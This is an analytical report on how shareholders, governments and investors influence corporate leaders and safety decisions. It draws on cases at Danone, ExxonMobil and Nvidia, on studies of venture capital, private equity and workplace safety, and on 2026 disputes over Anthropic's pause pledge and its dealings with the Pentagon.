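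Danone, the French maker of yoghurt and bottled water, had gone further than Etsy by writing a social mission into its articles of association under a 2019 French law. More than 99% of the votes at its June 2020 meeting supported the change, and Emmanuel Faber, the chair and chief executive, told shareholders they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman. In November 2020 Bluebell Capital, a small London fund, wrote to the board calling for Faber's removal. Bluebell reportedly held about €20 million of shares in Danone, which was worth nearly €40 billion. Artisan Partners, an American fund manager which held about 3% of Danone, joined the criticism in early 2021.

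On 1 March 2021 the board first tried a compromise in which Faber would remain chair while it looked for a new chief executive. The two investors said that this was not enough, and on 14 March the board removed him from both jobs. Danone's shares had fallen by about a quarter in 2020, and Faber had announced plans to cut up to 2,000 jobs, which lost him support among staff. French newspapers also described a long quarrel among the directors. The two investors could succeed with little more than 3% of the shares between them because many of the people with real power already had doubts about him.

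Danone kept its legal mission after Faber left. The investors said they objected to the company's results and governance. It was easy for them to support the mission, since it did not commit Danone to particular spending. Having the mission in the company's articles did not protect Faber, the executive most committed to it.

Investors can also push companies to plan further ahead. Engine No. 1, a new fund, held about $40 million of ExxonMobil's shares in December 2020 when it argued that the oil company had no credible plan for a world that burned less oil. It nominated four candidates for the twelve-member board. Three won seats at the May 2021 annual meeting because BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together held about a fifth of the shares, each supported some of them. Several large public pension funds did too.

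Engine No. 1 held only one in every 5,000 votes at ExxonMobil. It could persuade other shareholders partly because the company's returns had been poor for years, which gave even investors who didn't care about the climate a reason to vote for change. Darren Woods remained chief executive. ExxonMobil later announced a target for cutting emissions from its own operations, but it also spent about $60 billion on buying Pioneer, a shale oil producer. A campaign for a longer-term aim can win board seats without changing most of a company's strategy.

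### How Nvidia lost and regained its chief executive

Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI models and owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had run it for 33 years. He owned about 3.5% of the company in November 2026 and had no supervoting shares, so the board could dismiss him at any time, as IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Sinks 8% to $159 After Jensen Huang Resigns* pointed out.

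In early November, newspapers reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China has denied that she was a spy. She had worked for Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that US prosecutors are investigating over possible chip smuggling. A second report said he had had an affair with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. The directors met on 11 November to consider removing him, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). They accepted his resignation that day and announced it on 12 November. None of the reports describes a shareholder forcing him out.

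Within two days of the announcement, shareholders called for Huang to come back, or at least for the board to wait. Altimeter, the firm that had written to Zuckerberg, and Atreides Management published a letter asking for a "slow, measured, and deliberate process" that kept his return possible. They acknowledged that refusing him was "the Board's prerogative" (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia Shareholders Push For Slow, Measured CEO Search*, 2026). The two firms held about 10.6 million of Nvidia's roughly 24.6 billion shares.

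Some pressure came from customers. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX buys Nvidia's chips, signed an online petition to reinstate Huang and warned that "critical deals will be lost" without him. The petition claimed more than 130,000 signatures, including over 6,000 from people who said they worked at Nvidia, but its organisers did not verify anyone's identity, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Joins 130,000 Petition Signers Demanding Jensen Huang Return*. Someone also forged a letter in which senior executives threatened to leave for a SpaceX project unless the board resigned, a threat similar to one OpenAI's staff actually made in 2023.

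On 17 November Huang wrote that he would be "honored" to return. The same day, Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, told investors that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO," according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's board chair says the company is not considering reinstating Jensen Huang*. The board had hired a search firm. On Sunday 22 November it voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to a securities filing. Nvidia announced the decision on Monday, saying that the directors were satisfied with his candour and had "received input from senior levels of the United States government."

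### Shareholders, the market or the president

The shareholders' letter and the petition came before Jones's refusal, so they had not been enough to change the directors' minds by then. Huang's shareholding gave him more leverage. Anyone who has held more than 3% of Nvidia for three years can nominate directors at its annual meeting, and Financial Express' *Can Jensen Huang still influence Nvidia board after resignation?* (2026) calculated that he could nominate two. But he would probably have had to wait until mid-2027, and other shareholders would have had to elect his nominees.

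Market pressure grew after the refusal. Nvidia's shares closed at $173.73 on the day before the resignation became public. They had fallen about 11% by 17 November and about 27% by the following weekend, when the price was about $126. Huang's departure cannot explain all of the fall. Investors were also worried about spending on AI and about a new Democratic majority in Congress, and the shares had already dropped more than $65 from their October high before he resigned.

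Political pressure came at the same time. President Donald Trump, who had repeatedly praised Huang, said over the weekend that he hoped the board would rehire him. Vice President JD Vance also made the case to the directors, a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press (*Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, carried by Action News Jax). Semafor reported that Trump dialled into a board meeting. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Incompetent or pragmatic?* that Trump had confirmed this to CNBC, but the Associated Press reported that he declined to say whether he had joined the call.

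Trump has claimed much of the credit, telling CNBC, "I believe my intervention was very important." Huang has denied that the president pressured the board. Both men have reasons to favor their own accounts, and the directors have not testified. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas to compel their testimony.

The market and the president also affected each other. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reported Trump as saying that the fall in the stock market had "probably" influenced his thinking, and that the directors were easy to convince once Nvidia's shares were dropping. Falling shares may have influenced the board in three ways: directly, by prompting Trump to intervene, and by making the directors more willing to listen to him. Lucian Bebchuk, who heads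 Harvard Law School's programme on corporate governance, named both the market and the president as pressures in The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers*. The available evidence is not enough to determine how much each contributed to the decision.

The government may also have given the directors information they wanted. Trump said that they had asked for assurances about national security and that his administration had provided them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Such an assurance would have helped a board that already regretted its refusal, because no investor could have answered the objection that Huang was a security risk. If Trump's account is accurate, he gave the directors a reason to do what shareholders wanted.

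Trump also held Nvidia shares, worth between $13 million and $62 million at the end of August, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in Truthout's *Huang Claims He Wasn’t Aware Trump Had Tens of Millions Invested*. The White House says he does not manage his own investments. His stake was far smaller than Altimeter's, so any influence he had came from his political office.

Nvidia's shares rose 31% on the day of the announcement, adding more than $900 billion to the company's value. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who studied Ben & Jerry's, told Kahn that the directors seemed to have served shareholders well, judging by that rise. Tejal Patel, whose organisation works with union pension funds, disagreed, arguing in *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job* (2026) that nothing about the company's prospects had changed and that investors had let themselves be dazzled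 by one man.

The rise in Nvidia's share price is a poor measure of what Huang is worth to the company. Investors learned on the same morning that he was back, that the White House supported Nvidia, and that the attorney general said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Any of these would have pushed the shares up. Fried's test also leaves out harm to people who own no shares. If a chief executive's conduct had helped China's armed forces get advanced chips, the share price would have reflected the fines and lost sales but little of the damage to security.

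Mint's *Nvidia shareholder writes open letter to board* reported a letter from a shareholder, Nahas Newman. He argued that all ten directors were defendants in a lawsuit accusing them of deferring too much to Huang, and that keeping him out would strengthen their defence. If so, they restored him despite a personal reason not to. They may now find him harder to supervise. A person familiar with the company's leadership told Bloomberg that directors could be vulnerable if Huang retaliated.

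The board set up a committee on national security and export controls, and its investigation of the suspected foreign intelligence effort continues. Nvidia said on 23 November that a new chief compliance officer would report to a committee of the board. WXXI News reported that a week later the company said the officer would also report to Huang. Huang told senators in December that he had not volunteered information about his affairs to the directors, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026).

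Commercial partners sometimes work through the government too. In August 2025 Trump called for Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, to resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Michael Dell, whose companies all do business with Intel, urged Trump or his aides to keep Tan, according to people quoted in TechSpot's *Satya Nadella, Jensen Huang, and Michael Dell all urged Trump*. Trump changed his mind after meeting Tan, and soon afterwards the US government announced that it would take a 10% stake in Intel. Tan may have kept his job because of the executives' appeals or because he was willing to accept the government as a shareholder.

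### What carries over to AI labs

Campaigns like those at Etsy, Danone and ExxonMobil depend on directors knowing that shareholders could vote them out. Outside shareholders do not ordinarily choose the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic, so an investor with 2% of either company could write an equally forceful letter but would have little chance of getting its own candidates elected to the board.

The WeWork and Stability cases are more relevant, because a shortage of cash made the founders' votes nearly useless. If Anthropic ran short of cash, a new investor could make its founders choose between accepting a new leader and going without the investor's money. OpenAI has no founder with voting control, but in the same position its Foundation would face that choice if it wanted to keep a chief executive.

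Nvidia's directors gave in even though nobody could have replaced them for months. Directors who are protected from shareholder votes may therefore still be vulnerable to a falling share price or a call from the White House. Anthropic has had a daily share price since November. A president who cared who led Nvidia and Intel might also care who leads a lab, and neither the Foundation nor the Trust was designed with that in mind.

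At both Nvidia and OpenAI, the board removed a celebrated founder over conduct or candour, and investors helped bring him back within two weeks. In most of the other cases, investors pushed leaders out. What investors wanted depended on whether they thought the leader was adding to the value of their shares, so the backers of a lab whose value rests on one admired executive may resist a dismissal more often than they demand one.

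None of these companies lost a leader because investors thought he was too careful with a dangerous product. Danone comes closest, but the dispute there was over profits and management. These cases can therefore show how investors remove or restore a chief executive, but they are weak evidence of whether investors would do so to speed up the release of an AI model.

### The campaigns that nobody remembers

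People remember these cases because they were dramatic, which makes them a misleading sample. Suppose investors privately press 200 chief executives to change course, 20 leave, and five of those departures make headlines. Someone who studied only those five would conclude that pressure always succeeds, although it removed one leader in ten. The famous cases also leave out executives who quietly gave investors what they wanted and kept their jobs.

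In 2013, the activist fund Starboard Value bought about $62 million of shares in Nvidia, a stake of roughly 0.8% in what was then an $8 billion company. Nvidia's directors worried that the fund would replace them and cut investment in CUDA, the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for general computing, according to Kim's *Nvidia tangos with an activist hedge fund*. Starboard wanted a board seat, one executive recalled, but the board resisted. The fund mainly asked Nvidia to buy back shares and spend less on side projects such as phone processors.

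That November Nvidia promised to buy back $1 billion of shares and authorised another $1 billion. The share price rose by about 20% over the next few months, and Starboard had sold its stake by March 2014. Huang kept his job, and Nvidia kept investing in CUDA, which much of modern AI came to depend on. He later said he remembered the meetings but did not particularly remember what they had discussed.

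## Statistical studies of investors, chief executives and safety

Economists reduce the bias that comes from studying famous cases by first gathering hundreds or thousands of companies and then counting how many lost a chief executive. There are too few AI labs for such a study. The large samples come from start-ups, listed companies, and businesses owned by private equity firms, which usually buy whole companies, run them for several years and sell them.

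### How venture investors divide votes and board seats

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, studied the contracts for 213 investments in 119 American companies. Fourteen venture capital firms supplied the contracts, which date from 1986 to 1999. Together, the investors typically owned about half of a company, the founders 30%, and staff and others the rest.

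Votes and board seats did not depend only on ownership, and many contracts reassigned them if the company did badly. In one contract, the investors got voting control if profit before interest and taxes fell below an agreed figure.

| Who has a majority | When the deal closes | If the company does badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors, of the votes | 53% of deals | 69% |
| Founders, of the votes | 24% | 12% |
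| Neither, of the votes | 24% | 19% |
| Investors, of the board seats | 25% | 36% |
| Founders, of the board seats | 14% | 12% |
| Neither, of the board seats | 61% | 52% |

On most boards, neither side had a majority because the two had to agree on who filled the remaining seats. Anthropic's seventh board seat reportedly works similarly.

Good results moved control in the other direction. In 95% of the deals, investors lost their special rights if the company listed at a high enough share price, typically three times what they had paid, because their special shares then turned into ordinary ones.

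In nearly 15% of the deals, investors held back part of the money until the company met a condition, and in two deals they paid only 5% at the start. Investors were more likely to hold back money when they already had most of the votes and board seats. Staged funding therefore did not mainly substitute for votes in these deals, though it may for Amazon at Anthropic.

Investors could also demand their money back in 79% of the deals, usually after five years. In about a third of those, a company that failed to pay had to give the investors control of the board or let them force a sale. The repayment clause reported in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was therefore less unusual than it might sound.

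The sample is not random. The 14 firms already had a relationship with the researchers, and 25% of the companies had gone public by the end of 1999, compared with 16% of all the companies those firms had ever funded. Kaplan and Stromberg also combined the stakes of all the venture funds in each company, typically four. An "investor majority" in the table may therefore consist of four minority investors who would have to agree to dismiss anyone.

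Investors' control also changes as a company grows. Kaplan and Stromberg found that investors held most of the board seats in 12% of first rounds but 25% of all rounds. *Evolution of Decision and Control Rights in Venture Capital Contracts* likewise reports that investors have more rights when they expect to sell their shares sooner. Hart, by contrast, wrote that venture capitalists have less control in late rounds. Both patterns can occur if investors gain control as they put in more money and lose it as the company succeeds.

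Ewens and Malenko, in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, tracked directors as they joined and left start-up boards. Founders usually control the board at first. After the second funding round, the typical board adds an independent director who can break ties, and investors take control later. Investors held most of the seats after the second round at about 60% of start-ups founded in 2002, but at only about 25% of those founded in 2013. Contracts from the 1990s therefore probably gave investors more control than investors in a sought-after company can get today.

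### When founders lose the top job

Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri studied about 170 young companies in California for *Venture Capital and the Professionalization of Start-Up Firms* (2002). Companies with venture funding were more likely to replace a founder with an outside chief executive, according to *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup*. About 40% of the replaced founders stayed at the company in another job. The study's main weakness is that venture capitalists choose companies they expect to grow quickly, which might outgrow their founders regardless of who funded them.

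*Prominent Investor Influence on Startup* found that well-known investors raise the rate at which start-ups replace chief executives, particularly at young companies with weak governance. However, well-known investors can choose among the best companies, so the result may reflect which companies they choose rather than their influence.

Noam Wasserman's *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003) followed 202 internet companies using event-history analysis, which estimates the chance that a founder who is still chief executive will lose the job in the next period. This method can include founders who were still in the job when the study ended. The chance rose sharply after the founder finished developing the product, and again after each new round of outside funding.

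The timing after a funding round fits the theory that investors gain bargaining power when a company needs cash, but a company that has just raised $20 million may also need someone who can run a sales force. The rise after a company finishes a product is better evidence of changing needs, because finishing a product does not by itself bring in a new investor.

Wasserman later told the writer Bennett Voyles that 52% of the founders in his data had lost the top job by the third round of financing, and that nearly three-quarters of those had not stepped down voluntarily. If both figures are right, investors and boards had forced nearly four in ten founders out of the job by then.

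The contracts usually gave investors more control after bad results, yet Wasserman's founders were more likely to be replaced after good ones. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen and Thompson, 2015), a study of 4,172 Danish start-ups, suggests that founders are replaced in both situations. Chen and Thompson proposed that the best and worst companies replace founders most often because the founder's ability fits the business poorly in both. Companies that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors among them grew considerably faster. These are correlations, so a company may have replaced its founder because it was already failing.

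### Does replacing a founder help the company?

A good test of how replacing a founder affects a start-up's performance would compare two similar start-ups, one of which replaced its founder for reasons unrelated to its prospects. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) looked for such reasons in employment law. They studied 11,929 American start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15% of which replaced at least one founder.

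A non-compete agreement stops an employee from joining a rival for a set period. When a state makes these agreements harder to enforce, experienced executives can change jobs more easily, so start-ups have less trouble finding someone to replace a founder. Ewens and Marx found that, across fourteen states that changed their rules, founders were more likely to lose their positions where the agreements became harder to enforce and less likely where they became easier to enforce.

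In an invented example, a looser law raises the number of replacements from 10 to 20 in every 100 start-ups, and the number of successful sales and listings from 15 to 19. If the law affected success only through replacements, the ten extra replacements produced the four extra successes, so each replacement raised a start-up's chance of success by 40 percentage points on average.

*Internet Appendix of “Founder Replacement and Startup Performance”* covers 8,879 start-ups. In a simple comparison, those that replaced a founder were about 6 percentage points less likely to go public or be bought on attractive terms. When the law changes were used to estimate the effect, replacing a founder raised the chance by about 42 points. The simple comparison probably makes replacement look harmful because start-ups in trouble replace founders more often.

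The direction of the result is more believable than its size, which is very uncertain. The 42-point estimate of the benefit has a margin of error that runs from about 11 to 73 points. Another version, which compares start-ups backed by the same venture firm, gives an estimate of 90 points. Its margin of error extends well past 100 points, although a probability cannot change by more than 100.

The method also measures the effect only for start-ups where the decision depended on finding a suitable outsider, and it fails if non-compete rules affect success in other ways, for example by letting rivals hire away a start-up's engineers. The researchers found no clear link between the law changes and the number of listings and acquisitions in a state, but that test was imprecise. They also disclosed that their data came from Correlation Ventures, a venture capital firm that Ewens advises and invests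 in. The result reflects well on venture capitalists, though this connection does not make it wrong.

Replacing a founder seemed to help more when the founder left the company altogether. But Ewens and Marx acknowledge that employees loyal to a founder may leave too, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. They also measure success as an investor would, so a lab that replaced a cautious founder, cut its safety testing and then went public at a high price would count as a success.

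### Activist funds and supervoting shares

*Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Alon Brav, Wei Jiang, Frank Partnoy and Randall Thomas, 2008) examines hedge fund campaigns at American listed companies from 2001 to 2006. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions. The funds in the sample seldom sought control and usually held less than a tenth of the shares, but they achieved all or part of what they wanted in about two-thirds of cases.

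In the year after an activist campaign began, chief executives of the targeted companies left at a rate about 10 percentage points higher than those of similar companies. This figure is a better guide to what an activist can do than the Etsy or Danone cases, because the sample includes campaigns that failed.

The study's main weakness is that funds choose their targets. An activist may pick a company whose directors are already tired of the chief executive, and then get credit for a departure that was coming anyway. Most of the campaigns in the study were also identified through the public filing that investors must make when they pass 5% of a company's shares and plan to influence it, so an investor who held 2% and complained privately would usually be missing.

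Founders can protect themselves from activists with supervoting shares. *CEO Turnover at Dual Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) compares American companies that had venture funding before they listed. The median chief executive stayed 5.6 years after the listing at companies with supervoting shares, and 4.4 years at similar companies with one class of share. The founders' stronger bargaining position may explain part of this gap, as with the share returns of such companies.

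### Injuries, deaths and pollution

None of these studies measured safety. Researchers who do measure it usually look at harms that companies must report, such as injuries at work.

In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel used injury records that American workplaces sent to the federal safety regulator. Stock-market analysts publish profit forecasts for listed companies, and managers dislike falling short. The researchers compared companies that met or barely beat the forecast, whose managers were more likely to have strained to reach it, with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably.

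Injury rates in that group were roughly 5% to 15% higher. A company with 1,000 workers that would normally have 40 injuries a year would have two to six more. Workloads were also heavier and discretionary spending lower, which suggests how the pressure reached workers. But unexpectedly high orders might both make workers busier and bring profits near the forecast, without any manager deciding to take risks.

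Private equity can free a company from short-term market pressure by taking it off the stock market. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw, 2021) uses a government survey to compare workplaces of listed American companies, before and after a buyout, with similar workplaces elsewhere. The annual injury rate fell by between 0.74 and 1 percentage point, or 11% to 15% of its earlier level, and stayed lower. The researchers attribute part of the improvement to the reduced market pressure. Private equity firms might also choose companies whose safety is easy to improve. Since employers report their own injuries, some of the fall could reflect less reporting.

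Private equity had the opposite effect in nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, by Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and Abhinav Gupta (2024), used patient records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Homes owned by private equity took in healthier patients, so a direct comparison between homes would mislead. Because people tend to choose a home near where they live, the researchers instead compared patients who happened to live closer to a private equity home with patients who lived closer to another kind.

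On that comparison, going to a private equity home raised short-stay patients' risk of death by 11%, or about 111 deaths for every 100 that would otherwise have occurred. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and it relies on the assumption that people who live near private equity homes are not less healthy in ways the records miss.

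A more recent study of hospitals had similar results. *Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* (Sneha Kannan and colleagues, 2025) compared 49 American hospitals that private equity firms had bought with similar hospitals that were not, from 2009 to 2019. Deaths of Medicare patients in emergency departments at the acquired hospitals rose by about 7 per 10,000 visits, or 13%, relative to the others, and the acquired hospitals cut staff and salary spending. Because the purchases were not random, some of the difference may come from problems the hospitals already had.

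In *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2020) compared the greenhouse gas emissions of private and listed companies from 2007 to 2016, accounting for industry, location and other characteristics. Independent private companies emitted less than listed ones and were less likely to be fined by the environmental regulator, while companies owned by private equity did not differ from listed ones. Private and listed companies may differ in ways the researchers could not observe, such as the age of their equipment.

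### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Who is harmed | What makes the company pay | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caskey and Ozel | Companies that just met profit forecasts, and others | Workers | Insurance premiums, lost work, unions | More injuries |
| Cohn and colleagues | Before and after a private equity buyout | Workers | The same | Fewer injuries |
| Gupta and colleagues | Private equity nursing homes and others | Patients | Inspections and lawsuits | More deaths |
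| Kannan and colleagues | Before and after a private equity purchase | Patients | Inspections and lawsuits | More deaths in emergency departments |
| Shive and Forster | Independent private, private equity and listed companies | The public | Fines, in some cases | Independent private companies polluted less |

The two studies of injuries are consistent with each other if safety depends on how long an owner is willing to wait for a return. A manager trying to meet this quarter's forecast gains from postponing a repair, even if an accident next year costs more. A private equity firm that expects to own the factory for five years will probably still own it when the accident happens, and fewer injuries can lower the factory's insurance premiums before the firm sells it.

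A longer wait did not protect the nursing-home patients. Injuries to workers quickly cost a factory money. A nursing home that employs fewer nurses saves on wages immediately and may lose very little money when more patients die, because frail patients may not be able to judge their care or move elsewhere. The harm from greenhouse gases is spread even more widely, over people who never deal with the company.

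Owners also respond less to harm that they cannot measure. A factory can count its injuries each year, but a single nursing home could not easily tell that it had caused an 11% rise in deaths. To detect the rise, the researchers needed records from across the country and a way to correct for who chose which home. An investor who wanted safe homes might have bought one of these without knowing about the extra deaths.

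Caskey and Ozel found that the link between earnings forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were stronger, where insurance premiums rose more with claims, and where companies did more business with the government. This is some of the most useful evidence for AI labs because it suggests that the same financial pressure does less damage when rules or contracts make the company pay for accidents.

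The worst risks from AI models are more like the nursing home and emissions cases than the factory cases, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders and there is no agreed way to measure the danger beforehand. Large customers can test a model and switch to another lab, which should discourage ordinary faults such as unreliable answers, but they have less reason to leave over a danger to other people.

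### What the studies leave out

Most of the safety studies concern owners who bought the whole company, or pressure from the stock market in general. A private equity firm that owns a nursing home can order it to employ fewer nurses, while Amazon and Google can only try to persuade Anthropic's board. The effects of full ownership may therefore be much weaker, or absent, at a lab whose investors hold 15%.

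Shive and Forster offer a little evidence on smaller shareholders. Among listed companies, those with more mutual fund ownership had lower emissions. The funds might have pressed for cleaner operations or simply preferred to buy cleaner companies. The result does not support the idea that minority investors always make companies more dangerous.

None of the studies measures the effect of an investor also being the company's main supplier, so the results on founder replacement probably leave out much of the influence that a cloud company could have over a lab.

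The largest gap in the evidence concerns rare disasters. If investor pressure doubled a lab's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, researchers who watched six labs for ten years would have a 94% chance of seeing no catastrophe without the pressure and an 89% chance with it. Seeing none would therefore give them almost no evidence about whether the pressure was dangerous.

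Researchers could count smaller failures instead, but the rates of small and large failures can move in different directions. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A review panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that its dangerous processes were under control. A study that measured safety by those injury rates would have recorded an improvement before the explosion. Similarly, a lab that reported fewer wrong answers from its models each year could mislead its investors about whether those models might help someone build a weapon.

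## Safety decisions at AI labs that depend on outside capital

None of the large studies covers decisions about AI models, so the claim that investors make labs less safe rests on an argument and a few recent decisions. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Investors gain when a lab grows quickly.
2. Some safety measures slow a lab's growth.
3. Investors can affect what a lab's leaders do.
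4. Therefore, a lab that answers mainly to investors will take fewer precautions than the public would want.

### Objections to the argument

Investors who own many companies could lose more from an AI disaster than they could gain from one lab. Suppose a fund has $100 billion, of which $2 billion is in a lab. Releasing a model without further tests would raise the lab's value by 10%, or $200 million for the fund, but it might cause a disaster that halves the value of everything the fund owns. The fund should want more tests if the chance of disaster is above about 0.4%. An investor whose only asset is a $2 billion stake in the lab, and who would lose all of it in a disaster, should accept a chance of up to about 9%.

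This objection applies best to pension funds and index funds, which own shares across the whole economy. Founders and staff with most of their wealth in one lab are closer to the second investor. Even the fund would accept a 1 in 300 chance of disaster if it counted only its own losses, though few members of the public would accept that risk. The fund would also gain little by asking this lab to wait if it expected a rival to release a similar model anyway.

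Some safety measures help a lab grow, which weakens the second premise. Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), and a business that lets an AI agent use its computers needs the agent to follow instructions. A reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff. Labs must also consider lawsuits, which deter a rich lab more than a poor one because a lab cannot pay more than it has. Anthropic had around $250 billion after its listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*, so it could pay for a very large accident, though not for a catastrophe.

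These incentives apply to harm that customers notice or courts can trace to a particular lab. Checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes time and gives most customers nothing they would pay for. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to check whether Anthropic discloses safety incidents and testing, and to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what it earns from its best models.

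The third premise holds more strongly at some times than at others. Outside shareholders do not choose the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic, and a lab with plenty of cash can disappoint them. Mint cites a Financial Times analysis that a weak share price may not change Anthropic's priorities now that it has raised so much money. OpenAI still needs private investors, who may become more demanding after seeing how Anthropic's shares performed.

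Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the lab would choose less safety than the public would want, not that it would choose more if it answered to someone other than its investors. Founders, staff or a government might also choose too little safety, and competition could hurry even a lab with no outside investors.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that capital "bets on speed" and will not let AI companies slow down. As evidence, it cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of compute in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments on that scale make delay expensive, since a lab must pay for the compute whether or not it has a new model to sell. But some decisions in 2026 slowed labs down or lost them business.

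| Decision in 2026 | More or less cautious | Investors' influence | Other likely causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | Less | Only inferred, from the timing | Competition; founders' own shares |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February and March | More | Documented in press reports: investors urged de-escalation, but Anthropic kept its limits | Founders' beliefs; staff; customers |
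| Anthropic's prospectus makes slowing down depend on rivals, October | Less | Only inferred, from its audience | Competition; legal caution |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training, August and September | More | None reported | Security failures; politics; staff |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | More | None reported | An unreliable product; politics; staff |
| OpenAI's president cancels a political donation, September | More, indirectly | None reported | Staff |

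### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, used to include a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company removed that promise on 24 February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article. It adopted nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review in some cases instead. Anthropic would now pause only if it led the field and saw a material risk of catastrophe, according to another newsletter, Memorandum.

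Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month. New investors might well have preferred a lab that had not promised to stop, but no public report describes one asking for the change. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead." Kaplan owns a large stake in Anthropic, so his own financial interest could have affected his view without outside pressure.

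Competition and investor pressure would lead to different policies at a lab that is ahead. An investor who cared only about profit would want that lab to press on. Kaplan's argument about competition is much weaker in this case, because the lab could pause for a while without falling behind. Anthropic kept a commitment to pause when it is ahead, which fits Kaplan's explanation better than investor pressure. The commitment may still do little to constrain Anthropic, because the company decides for itself whether it is ahead and, in a close race, could always find reasons to doubt that it is.

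In June, three days after filing confidentially for its listing, Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help build their successors. In the report, it said it would pause only if its main competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic had already given the same reason in February, before the filing, so the filing does not explain it. Investors can still increase competitive pressure without asking for anything, because a lab that falls behind will find it harder to raise money.

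### The Pentagon dispute

Within days of dropping the pledge, Anthropic risked a large part of its business over a different commitment. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let Claude power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a "supply-chain risk", and President Donald Trump ordered government agencies to stop using its products within six months.

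The military contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue (Mathews, 2026, *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*). The designation could have cost far more, because Hegseth said that government contractors would have to stop using Claude in any part of their business. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that his words, taken literally, would also have forced Nvidia to stop selling Anthropic chips essential to Anthropic's survival. Anthropic argued that Hegseth had no authority to extend the restriction beyond defence contracts.

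Reuters spoke to seven people about the investors' response. Amodei discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives. Investors repeated their support but said they wanted a solution, and some approached their own contacts in the Trump administration. A few were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem."

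This is the best-documented case of investors trying to influence an AI lab's position on safety, although most of the sources are anonymous. The investors seem to have wanted Anthropic to change its tone and find a compromise, but the reports do not show them asking as a group for it to drop its limits. Some told Reuters that if Amodei appeared to give in, he would alienate staff and the many consumers who had come to Claude because of his stance. Claude had just become the most-downloaded free app in Apple's store. Staff and customers thus affected what investors thought was good for their investment.

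Investors also disagreed with one another. Mathews interviewed six of Anthropic's roughly 270 investors. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position, and J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities "with far fewer constraints." Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. None of the six was among the largest holders, whose opinions probably mattered more.

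Amazon had the most to lose because it was both a shareholder and a supplier. When Anthropic came up at a meeting with Hegseth, Jassy declined to take its side, two people briefed on the meeting told Albergotti (2026, *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*). He may have disagreed with Anthropic or wanted to protect Amazon's own relationship with the government. The other investors' silence is even harder to interpret, because one of them told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked for silence. Amazon and Nvidia also belong to an industry group that wrote to Hegseth expressing concern about the designation.

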